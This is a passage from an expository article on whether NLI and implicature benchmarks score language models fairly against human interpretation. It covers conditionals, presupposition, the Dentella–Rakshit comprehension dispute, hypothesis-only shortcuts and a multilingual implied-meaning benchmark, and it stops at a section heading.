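People perfected the standard conditionals over 88% of the time but gave the biscuit reading only 57% of the time. These rates were stable across the four languages and close to the 82% and 58% that Ebru Evcen and David Barner had found among English speakers with a different method. The choice of example sentences may have affected the results. The lawn sentence is a promise, and according to *The Processing of Negation and Polarity*, psychologists have suggested that promises and threats are especially likely to trigger perfection. The pizza sentence is a little unnatural, because people normally say such things to the person who might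 be hungry.

Most of the models fell into two groups. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, drew no conclusion from a false if-clause, which Morosi and colleagues describe as following the truth table. Eight others, including Llama 3.3, Kimi K2 and Grok 4 Fast, read both kinds of conditional as "if and only if". That reading gives the expected answer about Paul's money, but implies that there is no pizza unless John is hungry. The remaining five fitted neither pattern. Morosi and colleagues ran the tests in October and November 2025, so the results are now about a year old.

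Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer to 97.2% of the standard conditionals and 16.7% of the biscuit conditionals. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.1% and 2.8%. Each percentage is based on 36 answers, nine in each language. Morosi and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 83.3% for Llama 3.3, the highest of any model, but the average of its two scores above is 57%. The higher figure probably includes the control items, on which most models did well.

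Morosi and colleagues attribute the results to a "Decontextualization Bias", a tendency toward literal meaning when a richer interpretation competes with it. This fits the first group of models but not the second, which reads every "if" as "if and only if" and so always goes beyond the literal meaning, even where people wouldn't. Neither group changes its reading to suit the sentence.

The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between reasoning models and general-purpose ones. But they classify seven of the twelve models in the first group as reasoning models, compared with two of the eight in the second. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with Kou and colleagues' finding that thinking usually makes models read "some" more literally. The accuracy comparison could easily miss such a difference because its averages appear to include the control items.

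### Scoring "cannot tell"

A logician would answer "cannot tell" to both critical questions, which is wrong under the answer key. Morosi and colleagues sorted people's typed answers into true, false and undetermined before marking them, but sorted the models' answers into only true and false. They don't explain how they classified replies such as "Mary's statement doesn't settle this".

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores suggest that such replies counted as errors. A model that always says "no" gets every standard conditional right and every biscuit conditional wrong, and one that always says "yes" does the reverse, so in both cases the two scores add up to 100%. Gemini's add up to only 14%. To score that low using only "yes" and "no", it would have had to say repeatedly that Paul got money he hadn't earned and that there was no pizza. It is much more likely that Gemini usually declined to draw a conclusion.

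The table compares the key that Morosi and colleagues used with a logical key, on which "cannot tell" is correct for every critical item. Some of the logical scores are upper limits, because an answer that didn't match the expected reading could have been the opposite "yes" or "no" rather than "cannot tell".

| Reader | Standard, their key | Biscuit, their key | Average, their key | Average, logical key |
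|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | over 88% | 57% | about 72% | at most 28% |
| Always "if and only if" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always "cannot tell" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 97% | 17% | 57% | at most 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% | 7% | at most 93% |

Under the logical key, people would score at most 12% on the standard conditionals and 43% on the biscuit conditionals, which would be absurd because the 313 adults understood the questions. Their key avoids this, but it gives half marks to a reader who applies one rule mechanically and none to a careful logician. The difference between those two scores measures which rule a model applies, and neither rule depends on the sentence.

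As with "some", a perfect score wouldn't mean that a model answered as people do. A model that always gave the expected answer would differ from the human rates by about 28 points on average, and Llama 3.3 differs by about 25. The percentages also don't show whether most people switch between readings or whether some always give the biscuit reading and others never do.

Even the 88% is hard to interpret, because "no" is ambiguous. Asked whether, based on what Mary says, it is true that Paul got €50, one person might type "no" to mean that he didn't get it, which is conditional perfection. Another might mean that it doesn't follow from what Mary said, which is the literal reading. The scoring counts both answers as correct.

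The control items give some reason to think that the phrase "based on what Mary says" affected people's answers. People did worse when the context made the if-clause true and the main clause false than when it made both true. In the harder items, Mary's conditional supports "yes" but the context supports "no", and only "no" counted as correct. A follow-up question asking whether Paul definitely didn't get the money would show whether people who answer "no" mean that he didn't get it or that they can't tell.

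### The same inference under another key

Holliday and colleagues' 2024 test counts perfection, reading "if" as "if and only if", as a mistake. They gave 29 models yes-or-no questions about patterns of inference, with 20 ordinary examples of each pattern and 20 using invented words such as "flugel" and "blimmed". One pattern, denying the antecedent, goes from "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was at the wedding" and "Mary was not at the wedding" to "Sue was not at the wedding". They scored a model as correct if it answered that this doesn't follow.

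This is the inference from the lawn not being mowed to Paul not being paid. When someone accepts it, psychologists commonly take that as a sign that they read "if" as "if and only if". *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) explains this practice and notes that there is no standard measure of how strongly people read "if" this way. The same answer can therefore count as a basic error in one study and as normal human interpretation in another.

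A reader who interprets "if" according to context could satisfy both answer keys. A promise of payment suggests "only if" more strongly than a remark about wedding guests does, and "can we infer" invites a stricter answer than a question about what happened to Paul. A model would get the wedding question wrong if it always read "if" as "if and only if", and the lawn question wrong if it never did.

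Holliday and colleagues also found that models mostly don't follow the truth table. Under the truth table, you can swap and negate the two halves of a conditional, so "If it's raining, it's not raining hard" implies "If it's raining hard, it's not raining". You can also add conditions to the if-clause, so "If the match is struck, it will light" implies "If the match is soaked in water and then struck, it will light". The models largely rejected both inferences, as people do.

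So "truth-table reader" may be too specific a name for the first group in Morosi and colleagues' study. Those models drew no conclusion from a false if-clause, but that is also the correct response on the rival account, in which "if" concerns a range of situations. The critical items therefore can't distinguish the two accounts. Questions about rain and wet matches could, but no one has reported putting them to those twelve models.

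The 2024 results are out of date as a measure of models' ability. On inferences whose validity nobody disputes, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, answered 89.5% correctly without reasoning step by step. The study's other weakness is that it tested no ordinary people and took its human standard from the judgements of philosophers and linguists.

*Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) adds some of the missing human data. People and models both did best on modus ponens, which means inferring "q" from "if p, q" and "p". Both were also more accurate on statements of possibility than on statements of necessity, though the sizes of the effects differed.

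A model's mistakes can also be informative. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) generated 383 problems on which a psychological theory predicts that people will draw a particular invalid conclusion. Suppose either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. In earlier experiments, 60% of people concluded that Mary has an ace. This doesn't follow, because Sally could have a king while John has a queen and another player has a jack.

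Among 38 models, those that users rated more highly in open comparisons were no more accurate on these problems, but more of their errors were ones people are predicted to make (a modest correlation of 0.36). So two models can get the same score against a logical answer key even when only one of them errs as people do.

### The marble under the cup

Modus tollens is the step from "if p, q" and "not q" to "not p", and it is about as secure as inferences get. Yalcin (2012), in *A Counterexample to Modus Tollens*, describes an urn of 100 marbles for which it seems to fail:

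| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 10 | 30 |
| Small | 50 | 10 |

Someone draws a marble at random and hides it under a cup. Two claims about it seem right:

- If the marble is big, then it's likely red. Of the 40 big marbles, 30 are red, or 75%.
- The marble is not likely red. Of all 100 marbles, 40 are red, or 40%.

Modus tollens implies that the marble is not big, but the description leaves a 40% chance that it is.

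The trouble comes from the word "likely", which concerns only the big marbles in the first claim, because the if-clause sets the small ones aside, but concerns all the marbles in the second. The truth table can't represent this shift. If "it's likely red" means the same in both claims, it is false, and a material conditional with a false main clause is true only if its if-clause is also false. Anyone using the table should therefore accept the first claim only if they already know that the marble is small.

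An answer key would be wrong to label "The marble is not big" an entailment because the pair has the form of modus tollens. With these numbers, 60% of the marbles are small, so someone who reads "most likely true" generously might still accept the label. With other numbers, the label is wrong even on that reading. Suppose the urn holds 90 big marbles, 48 of them red, and 10 small blue ones. Both premises hold, since a big marble is likely red (53%) and the marble is not likely red (48%), but the marble has a 90% chance of being big.

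Holliday and colleagues tried a similar case with "must". Suppose that if the dog Fido is not inside, he must be outside. Suppose also that it isn't true that he must be outside, since he might be inside. It doesn't follow that he is inside. Many models accepted inferences of this form when the second premise contained "not must", but some of them rejected the same inferences when it contained "might not". These models also accepted that the two wordings imply each other, so their answers were inconsistent. They may have accepted the "not must" version because it looks more like textbook modus tollens.

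Another of their tests uses a puzzle that Vann McGee published in 1985 as a counterexample to modus ponens. In their version, the Lakers are favourites to win a basketball championship, the Warriors come next and the Celtics are far behind. If the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. The Warriors probably won't win. The question is whether it is likely that, if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will.

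Suppose the Lakers have a 60% chance of winning, the Celtics 10% and the third team 30%. If the Lakers lose, the Celtics have a 10 in 40 chance, or 25%, so the answer is no. All the models that had done best on the undisputed inferences answered yes when they responded immediately, and most still often answered yes after reasoning step by step. *From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox* explains that the puzzle disappears when "if" is read as the material conditional, because the conclusion then means only that the Lakers or the Celtics will win, which has a 70% chance. A model that followed its truth table would be right to answer yes, but the models' answers about rain and matches suggest that they don't follow it. They more likely accepted the inference because it looks like modus ponens.

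Hasan and colleagues combined "if" with "probably" in their 2026 benchmark. In one pattern, the premises are that if Savir goes to the party, Ashwin will, and that Savir will probably go. The question is whether Ashwin will probably go, and the answer counted as correct is "yes". Accuracy was 70% across all 29 models and all wordings of the question. When the second premise was instead that Ashwin probably won't go, and the question was whether Savir probably won't, accuracy fell to 55%.

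Both labels depend on treating the conditional as certain. Neth (2019), in *Chancy Modus Ponens*, argues that the first pattern is invalid in general, although a restricted version survives. It certainly fails if the conditional is only likely. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Savir goes and an 80% chance that Ashwin goes if he does. If Ashwin never goes without Savir, Ashwin's chance is

0.6 × 0.8 = 48%

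which is no longer "probably". For the second pattern, Hasan and colleagues' own formula puts "probably" in front of the conditional, and in that form the pattern is invalid. The urn with 90 big marbles is a counterexample: a big marble is probably red, the marble is probably not red, and it is probably big. The prompts themselves state the conditional flatly, so a reader who takes it as certain should agree with the key. A reader who treats it as an ordinary remark about two people's plans has reason to hesitate, and would lose marks for doing so.

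### When the if-clause is beside the point

Psychologists disagree about what makes a conditional acceptable. On one view, people accept "if p, q" to the extent that q is probable given p. On another, they also want p to be a reason for q. Only the first view predicts that people will accept the sentence about Mark's socks, because the TV will probably be working whatever he is wearing.

Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, compared four models with human ratings that Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues had published in 2016. The comparison used 144 conditionals in 12 everyday scenarios. In one scenario, Nicole wants a tan but has sensitive skin and is bad at limiting her time in the sun. The if-clause can support the main clause (if she sunbathes, she will get sunburned), undermine it (if she sunbathes, her skin will stay pale) or have no bearing on it (if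 she knows what a computer is, she will get sunburned).

On a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, people gave supporting conditionals an average rating of 0.19. They rated unrelated conditionals about as low as undermining ones, with averages of −0.25 and −0.26. Probability explains part of this, since half of the unrelated conditionals had a main clause that was already unlikely. But relevance still had a significant effect on ratings after the researchers controlled for probability.

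The models rated the undermining and unrelated conditionals roughly as people did. With a plain prompt, only the larger Qwen 2.5 model, at 0.16, came close to people on the supporting ones, while the other three gave averages between 0.01 and 0.06. A statistical model separates the influence of relevance from that of probability:

| Model, plain prompt | Change as the probability of q given p goes from 0 to 1 | Supporting compared with unrelated |
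|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.35 | +0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.65 | +0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.38 | +0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.21 | +0.30 |

Llama 3.1 70B rated the conditionals almost entirely by probability, so it would probably accept the sentence about socks. The smaller Llama model was more sensitive to relevance. Three worked examples in the prompt raised the 70B model's preference for supporting conditionals over unrelated ones to 0.19, but they raised its preference for undermining conditionals over unrelated ones to 0.26, which doesn't look much like human judgement. The human figures aren't very precise, because as few as three people rated some of the conditionals, and all four models date from 2024.

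This difference would show up in an NLI test with the premise "Mark's TV is working" and the hypothesis about the socks. A reader who goes by probability should accept the hypothesis, since the TV is working in any case, while one who expects the "if" clause to give a reason should reject it or at least hesitate. An answer key based on the material conditional would label the hypothesis as entailed, but people's ratings suggest that many of them would reject it or hesitate.

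### Does Sara own a wetsuit?

Relevance also affects what people take a conditional to presuppose. They take "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up" to presuppose that John has a sister, but they may take "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" to presuppose only that John has a wetsuit if he is a diver. Both sentences have a possessive in the main clause, and according to an influential family of theories, both literally presuppose only a conditional. For the first sentence, this is that John has a sister if he flies to London. On these theories, listeners then decide whether to strengthen the conditional to the claim that John has a sister, or a wetsuit, regardless.

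One proposal is that listeners compare Pr(p | A, c) with Pr(p | c), where A is the if-clause, p the presupposition and c the background. Being a diver makes owning a wetsuit much more likely, so listeners conclude only that John has a wetsuit if he is a diver. Flying to London doesn't make having a sister more likely, so they conclude that John has one. The NLI label would then be neutral for "John has a wetsuit" and entailment for "John has a sister".

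Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, tested 90 such sentences on 120 people and four models. Both rated how likely the presupposition was to be true on a scale from 0 to 7. Half of the test included a line of background, such as where the person was from.

By the proposal, ratings should be high when the if-clause is irrelevant, because listeners then take the presupposition as plainly true. People's ratings went the other way. They gave about 5.3 when the if-clause was relevant and the possession was common, such as a student's smartphone, and much less when the if-clause was irrelevant, especially for rarer possessions. The models divided on this point. The table gives their average ratings with the line of background, and the rank correlation between each model's ratings and people's:

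| Model | Relevant | Somewhat relevant | Irrelevant | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.43 | 5.87 | 6.17 | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.43 | 6.57 | 6.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.07 | 4.70 | 4.30 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.00 | 5.80 | 5.73 | 0.38 |

The two small models shared people's preference for relevant if-clauses, while the two large ones had the opposite preference, as the proposal predicts. Azin and colleagues criticise GPT-5 for giving the same rating, 6, to the diver's wetsuit and to the wetsuit in "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit". They suggest that it relied on the possessive and ignored relevance. But it is sensible to infer from the coffee sentence that Sara has a wetsuit, and the instructions were to assume that the speaker was honest and reliable. People may have found the sentence strange, much as they disliked the unrelated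 conditionals about Nicole, and given lower ratings based on how many people own wetsuits.

Azin and colleagues also had another model check each explanation against a list of criteria from theories of meaning. GPT-5's explanations met 63% of the criteria and Gemini's met 61%, compared with 41% for Llama and 39% for Qwen. The researchers conclude that the models closest to people often lack coherent pragmatic reasoning, though they acknowledge that the larger models may just be better at writing explanations. The criteria may not describe how people make these judgements either, since people's ratings differ from what the proposal behind the test predicts, and nobody scored the 120 participants' reasoning against the same list.

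## When do labels make a model look less human-like than it is, and when more?

A model can score lower than another on a test and still answer more like people. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of sentences. On 80 of them, everyone chooses the label in the answer key. On the other 20, the key's label is neutral, but 70% of people draw an implicature and choose entailment, while 30% choose neutral. Three models all get the first 80 pairs right. On the other 20, one always answers neutral, one entailment and one contradiction.

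The score can then be compared with how often each model would give the same answer as a person picked at random. If mᵢ is the model's label for pair i and pᵢ(mᵢ) is the share of people who choose that label, the expected agreement over N pairs is

A = (1/N) Σ pᵢ(mᵢ)

The literal model gets (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.86, and the enriching model gets (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.94.

| Reader | Answer on the 20 disputed pairs | Score against the key | Expected agreement with a random person |
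|---|---|---|---|
| Literal model | neutral | 100% | 86% |
| Enriching model | entailment | 80% | 94% |
| Confused model | contradiction | 80% | 80% |
| Average person | 70% entailment, 30% neutral | 86% | 92% |

The literal model scores 14 points higher than the average person, a result people would normally call "superhuman". The enriching model appears to be worse than people, although its answers match theirs best. It also gets the same score as the confused model, which gives an answer that nobody chose.

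The key ranks the two models in the wrong order only when most people disagree with it. If q is the share of people who draw the inference and s is the share of disputed pairs, the enriching model's rate of agreement with people exceeds the literal model's by s(2q − 1), which is negative when q is below one half. With q at 40% and s at 20%, the literal model agrees with people more often, by 92% to 88%. A logical key would therefore rank the models wrongly for "some", which most of van Tiel's participants enriched, but correctly for "good", which most did not.

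Expected agreement is also an imperfect measure of how human-like a model is. The enriching model's 94% is higher than the 92% that two random people reach with each other, because the model always gives the majority answer and individual people sometimes don't.

### Was Molly kissed?

In real tests, nobody knows in advance whether a low score comes from something like the enriching model or the confused one. A dispute about this began in 2024. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) asked seven models and 400 people 40 yes-or-no questions about short texts with common verbs, no negation and no pronouns. One text is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Each model answered every question three times with no limit on length and three times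 when told to use one word.

Taken together, the models did no better than chance. ChatGPT-4 did best at 83%, followed by Falcon and Llama 2 at 66% each. People mostly answered correctly, and 51 of them made no errors. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lack real understanding of language.

A yes-or-no answer key has the same weakness as a binary label, though these items aren't NLI pairs. Another of the texts is "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", and the question is whether Molly was kissed. The expected answer is "no", but the text doesn't say whether anyone kissed Molly, so in NLI terms the pair is neutral. "No" has to cover both "the text rules it out" and "the text doesn't mention it". A reader could also answer "yes" because kissing is usually mutual, and Dentella and colleagues grant that some people may have read it that way.

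Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, gave the original study's questions to 120 new people. Half saw the text and question together, so they could reread the text. The other half saw the question only after the text and couldn't go back. Accuracy was 85% with rereading and 73% without it. It had been 90% in the original study. Falcon's one-word answers were right 76% of the time and GPT-4's 81%, so both models did better than the people who couldn't reread but worse than those who could.

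It is debatable whether models should be compared with people who could reread the text. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue for comparing them with people who could not, in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, the published version of the reanalysis. They say people reread mainly when they have failed to understand a text, so allowing it turns comprehension into puzzle-solving. But a model has the whole text available when it answers, and people have the same access only if they can reread. People who could reread still beat every model in the original study, though GPT-4 is only about 4 points behind.

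It is also unclear why the new participants did worse than the original ones even with rereading. Rakshit and colleagues point to two very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red, which they believe Dentella and colleagues counted in the human score. Dentella and colleagues write that they left the checks out. Including them would make little difference, because they made up 5% of trials, and adding that many perfect answers to the new results would raise the score only from 85.2% to 85.9%. The original participants also saw each question three times, which may have helped them.

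The pattern of errors is better evidence than the totals. Two fifths of the questions are about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually do to each other. People made more errors on these questions in both new conditions and in the original data, and so did Bard and Gemini, the two weakest models. A model that had only lost track of who did what to whom should have had as much trouble with "deceive" as with "kiss". So at least some of the "errors" seem to come from an inference people also make, which would put Bard and Gemini nearer to the enriching model than their scores suggest.

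### How the answers were marked

Some of the models' low scores came from how the original study marked their answers. Two coders working with Goldberg and colleagues judged that it had marked 25% of the open-length answers ungenerously or wrongly. For the published version, Rakshit and colleagues replaced the coders with 350 new raters and overturned a mark only if at least 80% of an answer's raters disagreed with it.

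| Outcome for the 840 open-length answers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from wrong to right | 191 | 23% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 54 | 6% |
| Original mark confirmed | about 275 | 33% |
| Raters too divided to decide | about 320 | 38% |

The net gain is 137 answers, or 16 percentage points across the seven models. But the exact size of the correction is uncertain, because the raters were too divided to settle more than a third of the answers and some answers had only five raters.

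Some of the original marks look like mistakes. Falcon answered that Molly had laughed at Andrew, as the text states, but got no credit. Other marks depend on how "cannot tell" answers are scored. When asked whether Molly hugged John, a Mistral model replied that the text didn't give enough information. This answer means the same as the neutral label, but it was marked wrong. It should probably have passed under the study's coding rules, which accept open-length answers that contain no clear error, even if they don't give the expected answer directly.

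The same reply can be plainly wrong on another question. Gemini was told that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck. It answered at length that it was impossible to know whether anyone had read to Franck, although the text states that John did. A coding rule that always accepts "cannot tell" would accept this answer along with the sensible one about Molly and John.

The models were also inconsistent. Each model gave the same answer all three times to between 66% and 83% of questions, whereas people almost never changed their answers. A faulty key can't explain this, because a reader who interprets a question unusually should still answer it the same way each time. Rakshit and colleagues suggest instead that a model may treat a repeated question as a sign that its previous answer was wrong. They therefore didn't compare the models' consistency with people's, and asked their own participants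 each question only once.

### A reply of sorts

Dentella and colleagues don't seem to have answered the reanalysis directly, but three of them had made a relevant argument earlier, in a dispute over judgements of grammaticality. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that applying different standards to people and models makes the models look better than they are. That objection applies to parts of the reanalysis. Only the people had to answer from memory. Rakshit and colleagues also compared the probabilities Llama 2 gave to "yes" and "no", and found that the expected answer was more probable on every question, but nobody can measure people that way.

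Two of the original authors have since taken part in a larger study with the same questions. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, translated and adapted them into 11 more languages. The table gives estimated accuracies for four of the 12:

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
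| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

The English figures don't settle the dispute, since a gap of 3 points for Grok-3 could easily come from the design. The Japanese figures are harder to explain that way. People gave the expected answer 98% of the time, so hardly any of them can have been misled by the possibility that the kissing was mutual, yet the models did little better than guessing. Whatever is wrong with the English questions, these three models had real trouble with the Japanese versions. All three are now old, and none wrote out long reasoning before answering. Rakshit and colleagues found that the reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 matched the answer key on every English question.

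A perfect score may make a model look more human-like than it is. People who can reread score 85%, partly because they assume that kisses are mutual. A model that never assumes this resembles the literal model in the constructed example, which also scored 100%. Rakshit and colleagues make much the same point when they ask whether models should give idealised answers or human ones.

### Expert keys and the wording of prompts

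In the same dispute, the experts' key conflicted with ordinary speakers' judgments of a few sentences. Dentella and colleagues had opened their paper with sentences whose grammaticality GPT-3 and ChatGPT-3.5 misjudged. Goldberg and colleagues asked their participants to rate seven of these from 1 to 7, and for six of them the average rating fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the key. "More people have been to Russia than I have" is ungrammatical in the key because it compares a number of people with one person, but participants gave it an average of 4.85. "Dogs dogs dog dogs" is grammatical in the key ("dog" can be a verb meaning "follow") but averaged 2.08. The two models' judgments matched the participants' average ratings on five of the seven. Seven sentences chosen for their difficulty can't support a general conclusion, but people shared most of the models' "errors" on these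 sentences.

A model can also score low because it doesn't answer in the expected form. Korde and Resnik (2025), in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, reran a test of indirect answers, in which a model decides whether a reply means "yes" or "no". Three of the original prompts began with "Finish the following text:". On these prompts, Cohere's Command R+ scored between 0.8% and 1.5%, because it hardly ever produced a "yes" or a "no". When Korde and Resnik added the words "with yes or no", it scored between 79% and 80%. They used the same model both times, so its grasp of indirect answers can't have changed.

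Forcing the model to fill in a form doesn't remove the problem. Korde and Resnik had GPT-4o enter "true" or "false" in a single field. It was right 80% of the time when they named the field "answer_is_yes" and 70% when they named it "implicature_value". Researchers would usually treat a ten-point gap between two models as a finding about the models, but this gap came from a single model.

### Right label, wrong reading

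A model can also get more credit than it deserves, as one of the replies that Goldberg and colleagues list as wrongly marked shows. In the text, Cleo kisses Alice, and Mary kisses them both. Asked whether Mary was kissed, Llama 2 answered "no", which matches the answer key. It then explained that Mary was the recipient of the kisses, and that therefore nobody had kissed her. Goldberg and colleagues count the reply as correct because it gives the expected answer. The original coders seem to have been right to reject it, since the explanation reverses the roles and contradicts itself. A test that records only "yes" or "no" would have marked the reply correct.

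Researchers found in 2018 that a model could get many NLI labels right without reading the premise. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MNLI, where guessing would get about a third. Adam Poliak and colleagues reported similar results for several other collections in the same year. The cause was the way workers had written the hypotheses:

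1. A worker who needs a sentence that is definitely false of a photograph can get one quickly by writing that nobody is in it.
2. Many workers do this, so "nobody" appears mostly in hypotheses labelled contradiction.
3. A model trained on these pairs learns to answer "contradiction" when it encounters "nobody".
4. The test pairs come from the same kind of workers with the same habits, so the rule works there too.

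The result shows that a model could get a respectable score without the premises, but it doesn't prove that any particular model ignored them. Gururangan and colleagues then scored existing models on only the items their classifier had got wrong, and the models' accuracy fell sharply.

Such a model can also seem more human-like than it is on the measure of agreement from the constructed example. If the premise describes a crowded beach and the hypothesis is "Nobody is outside", people and the model both choose contradiction, which is also the answer in the key. Their labels match even though the people compared two sentences and the model reacted to a single word.

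Another shortcut uses both sentences but ignores their structure. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen wrote pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words without following from it. "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor", and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't entail "The artist slept". BERT and other models trained on MNLI labelled most such pairs as entailments, although they scored well on MNLI itself. Ordinary collections contain few pairs like these, so a model that equates shared words with entailment rarely gets a wrong answer as a result. Despite their other faults, the questions about John, Mary and Lucy guard against this shortcut, because the names and the verb are nearly the same whether the answer is "yes" or "no".

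These findings are old, and they concern models trained on thousands of examples from the collection they were tested on. Most current models answer from general training, so they are less likely to pick up the patterns of one collection, although SNLI and MNLI have been public for so long that their pairs may well be in the training text. The underlying problem still persisted after 2019. DeBERTa accepted hypotheses that merely repeated clauses from their premises, and thinking made Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer "yes" more often even when the speaker's sentence was left out.

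A model may also interpret the sentences properly but always in the same way, which happens to match the answer key. Llama 3.3 did this with "if", and Qwen3-8B did it with "some" after long thinking. Each model could get its high score without distinguishing between kinds of sentences.

A model that matches the human score may still not answer as people do. On the test that Korde and Resnik reran, GPT-4 scored 86.1% without examples, and people had averaged 86% in the original study. With only two possible answers, a model and a person who each score 86% might miss the same items and agree every time, or miss entirely different items and agree on 72%. Some of the person's misses may not be mistakes. In one item, someone asks whether a couple have found another school for the children, and the reply is "We're still shopping around." The answer key labels this reply "yes", but Korde and Resnik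 read it as "no", as most people presumably would, so a model is marked correct only if it misunderstands the reply.

### Conquering a fort

Results from September 2026 suggest that doubtful labels don't explain every low score on implied meaning. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on implied meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one example, a teacher tells Rahul in Hindi that he has conquered a fort by passing the exam, a common exaggeration used as praise. In another, a father exclaims in Malayalam that he can't even breathe in the house, and all the models took him to be having trouble breathing.

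The NLI part of the benchmark contains many hypotheses that fit the words of the premise but contradict what the speaker means. When the correct label was contradiction, the models chose entailment 53.8% of the time and contradiction 23.1%, which leaves about 23% for neutral. Contradiction was the correct label for 57.5% of the items, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would have outscored every model in the study.

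The defence that the models were only being literal works fairly well for "some", because its literal meaning is part of what the speaker asserts, and many adults stop there. It is weaker for the teacher's sentence. Taken word for word, that sentence does entail that Rahul conquered a fort, and "entailment" would be right under a logical key. But the teacher isn't asserting anything about forts, and hardly any competent speaker of Hindi would conclude that Rahul had captured one. The models' answer would therefore agree poorly with people's judgments as well as with the actual key. On items like this, the models resemble the confused model, whose answer nobody shared.

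This depends on speakers reading the items as the labels assume, and the evidence for that is limited. One native speaker wrote the items for each language and the whole team reviewed them, but Singh and colleagues report no human score for the NLI items. The items about the fort and the breathless father hardly need one, but others might. When a woman answers an invitation in Hindi with "Let's see, I'll try", the benchmark treats this as a polite refusal, but some listeners would surely think she might come.

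The models also seem to favor the label "entailment" in general, but that doesn't fully explain their answers. They chose entailment 78.8% of the time when it was correct, 25 points more often than when the correct label was contradiction, so the sentences made some difference. The multiple-choice questions don't use the three labels. Each offers four interpretations, and in many cases one of the wrong ones is the literal meaning. When models got such a question wrong, they chose the literal meaning 59.1% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. The two formats have different biases, yet both suggest that the models mistakenly take sentences literally.

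The multiple-choice results also limit how severe the failure can be, because Gemma 4 31B, the best model overall, could usually recognise an implied meaning when it was written out as an option. It scored 86% on these questions and 43% on NLI, and all five models did better on multiple choice than on NLI in all four languages. The two formats use different items, so format alone may not explain the gap.

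Other features of the set-up probably lowered the scores somewhat. The languages were written in Latin letters, as many people type them. Using native scripts raised multiple-choice accuracy from 70.6% to 76.5% across the models and languages that Singh and colleagues retested. Replies were limited to 128 tokens, which leaves little room for written-out reasoning. The models had between 8 and 111 billion parameters, and the leading commercial ones were not among them. So the study is good evidence that these five models misread familiar expressions, but not that current models in general do.

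### Telling the cases apart

A model can score low because it misunderstood the sentences or because the answer key is flawed, and it can score high because it understood them or because it used a shortcut. Researchers can tell which happened by making a few changes to the test, most of which take little work.

| Check | If the model reads as people do | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Give people the same items in the same format | both miss the same items | the model misses items that people find easy |
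| Test the same words where nobody disputes the label | the model gets them right | it fails here too |
| Reword the question so that the opposite answer is correct | the answer changes | the model repeats its favourite answer |
| Remove the premise | accuracy falls to chance | accuracy stays high |
| Change a fact that matters to the speaker's meaning | the answer changes when people's does | the answer stays the same |

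No single row is enough to judge whether a model understands language as people do. BERT passed control items of the kind in the second row but still treated "good" and "excellent" as synonyms. A model that always takes "some" to mean "not all" would pass the first four checks on simple sentences and fail only the last.

The rewording in the third row has to be natural, or it will test something else. Hasan and colleagues' "Is it not correct that…?" is an example of an unnatural rewording.

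For the first row, the best test is to compare each difficult item with an easy version of the same sentence. In *Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant did this for seven structures that people find hard to follow. One is the garden-path sentence, whose opening leads readers to misinterpret its structure. In "The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book", a reader at first takes the solution to be what the student forgot. A model that reads as people do should lose accuracy on the same difficult versions as people, and not on the easy ones.

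Comparing a model's errors with people's works only for models of moderate ability. Very weak models fail on the easy versions as well as the hard ones, and very strong models rarely fail on either, so neither shows the human pattern of failing more often on the hard ones. The models that Amouyal and colleagues tested struggled most with garden-path sentences, but GPT-5 scored 93.7% on the other structures, leaving few errors to compare. It made no errors on the questions about kissing and hugging, so its answers there can't show whether it ever considered that the kiss might have been mutual.

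## Would finer labels or more annotators solve the problem?

Checks like these help to interpret a score after the test, but researchers have also tried to improve the answer key. They have added a label for implied content, replaced labels with probabilities, allowed several labels per pair with a paraphrase for each, and compared models' answers with the shares of people who chose each label.

### A label for implied content

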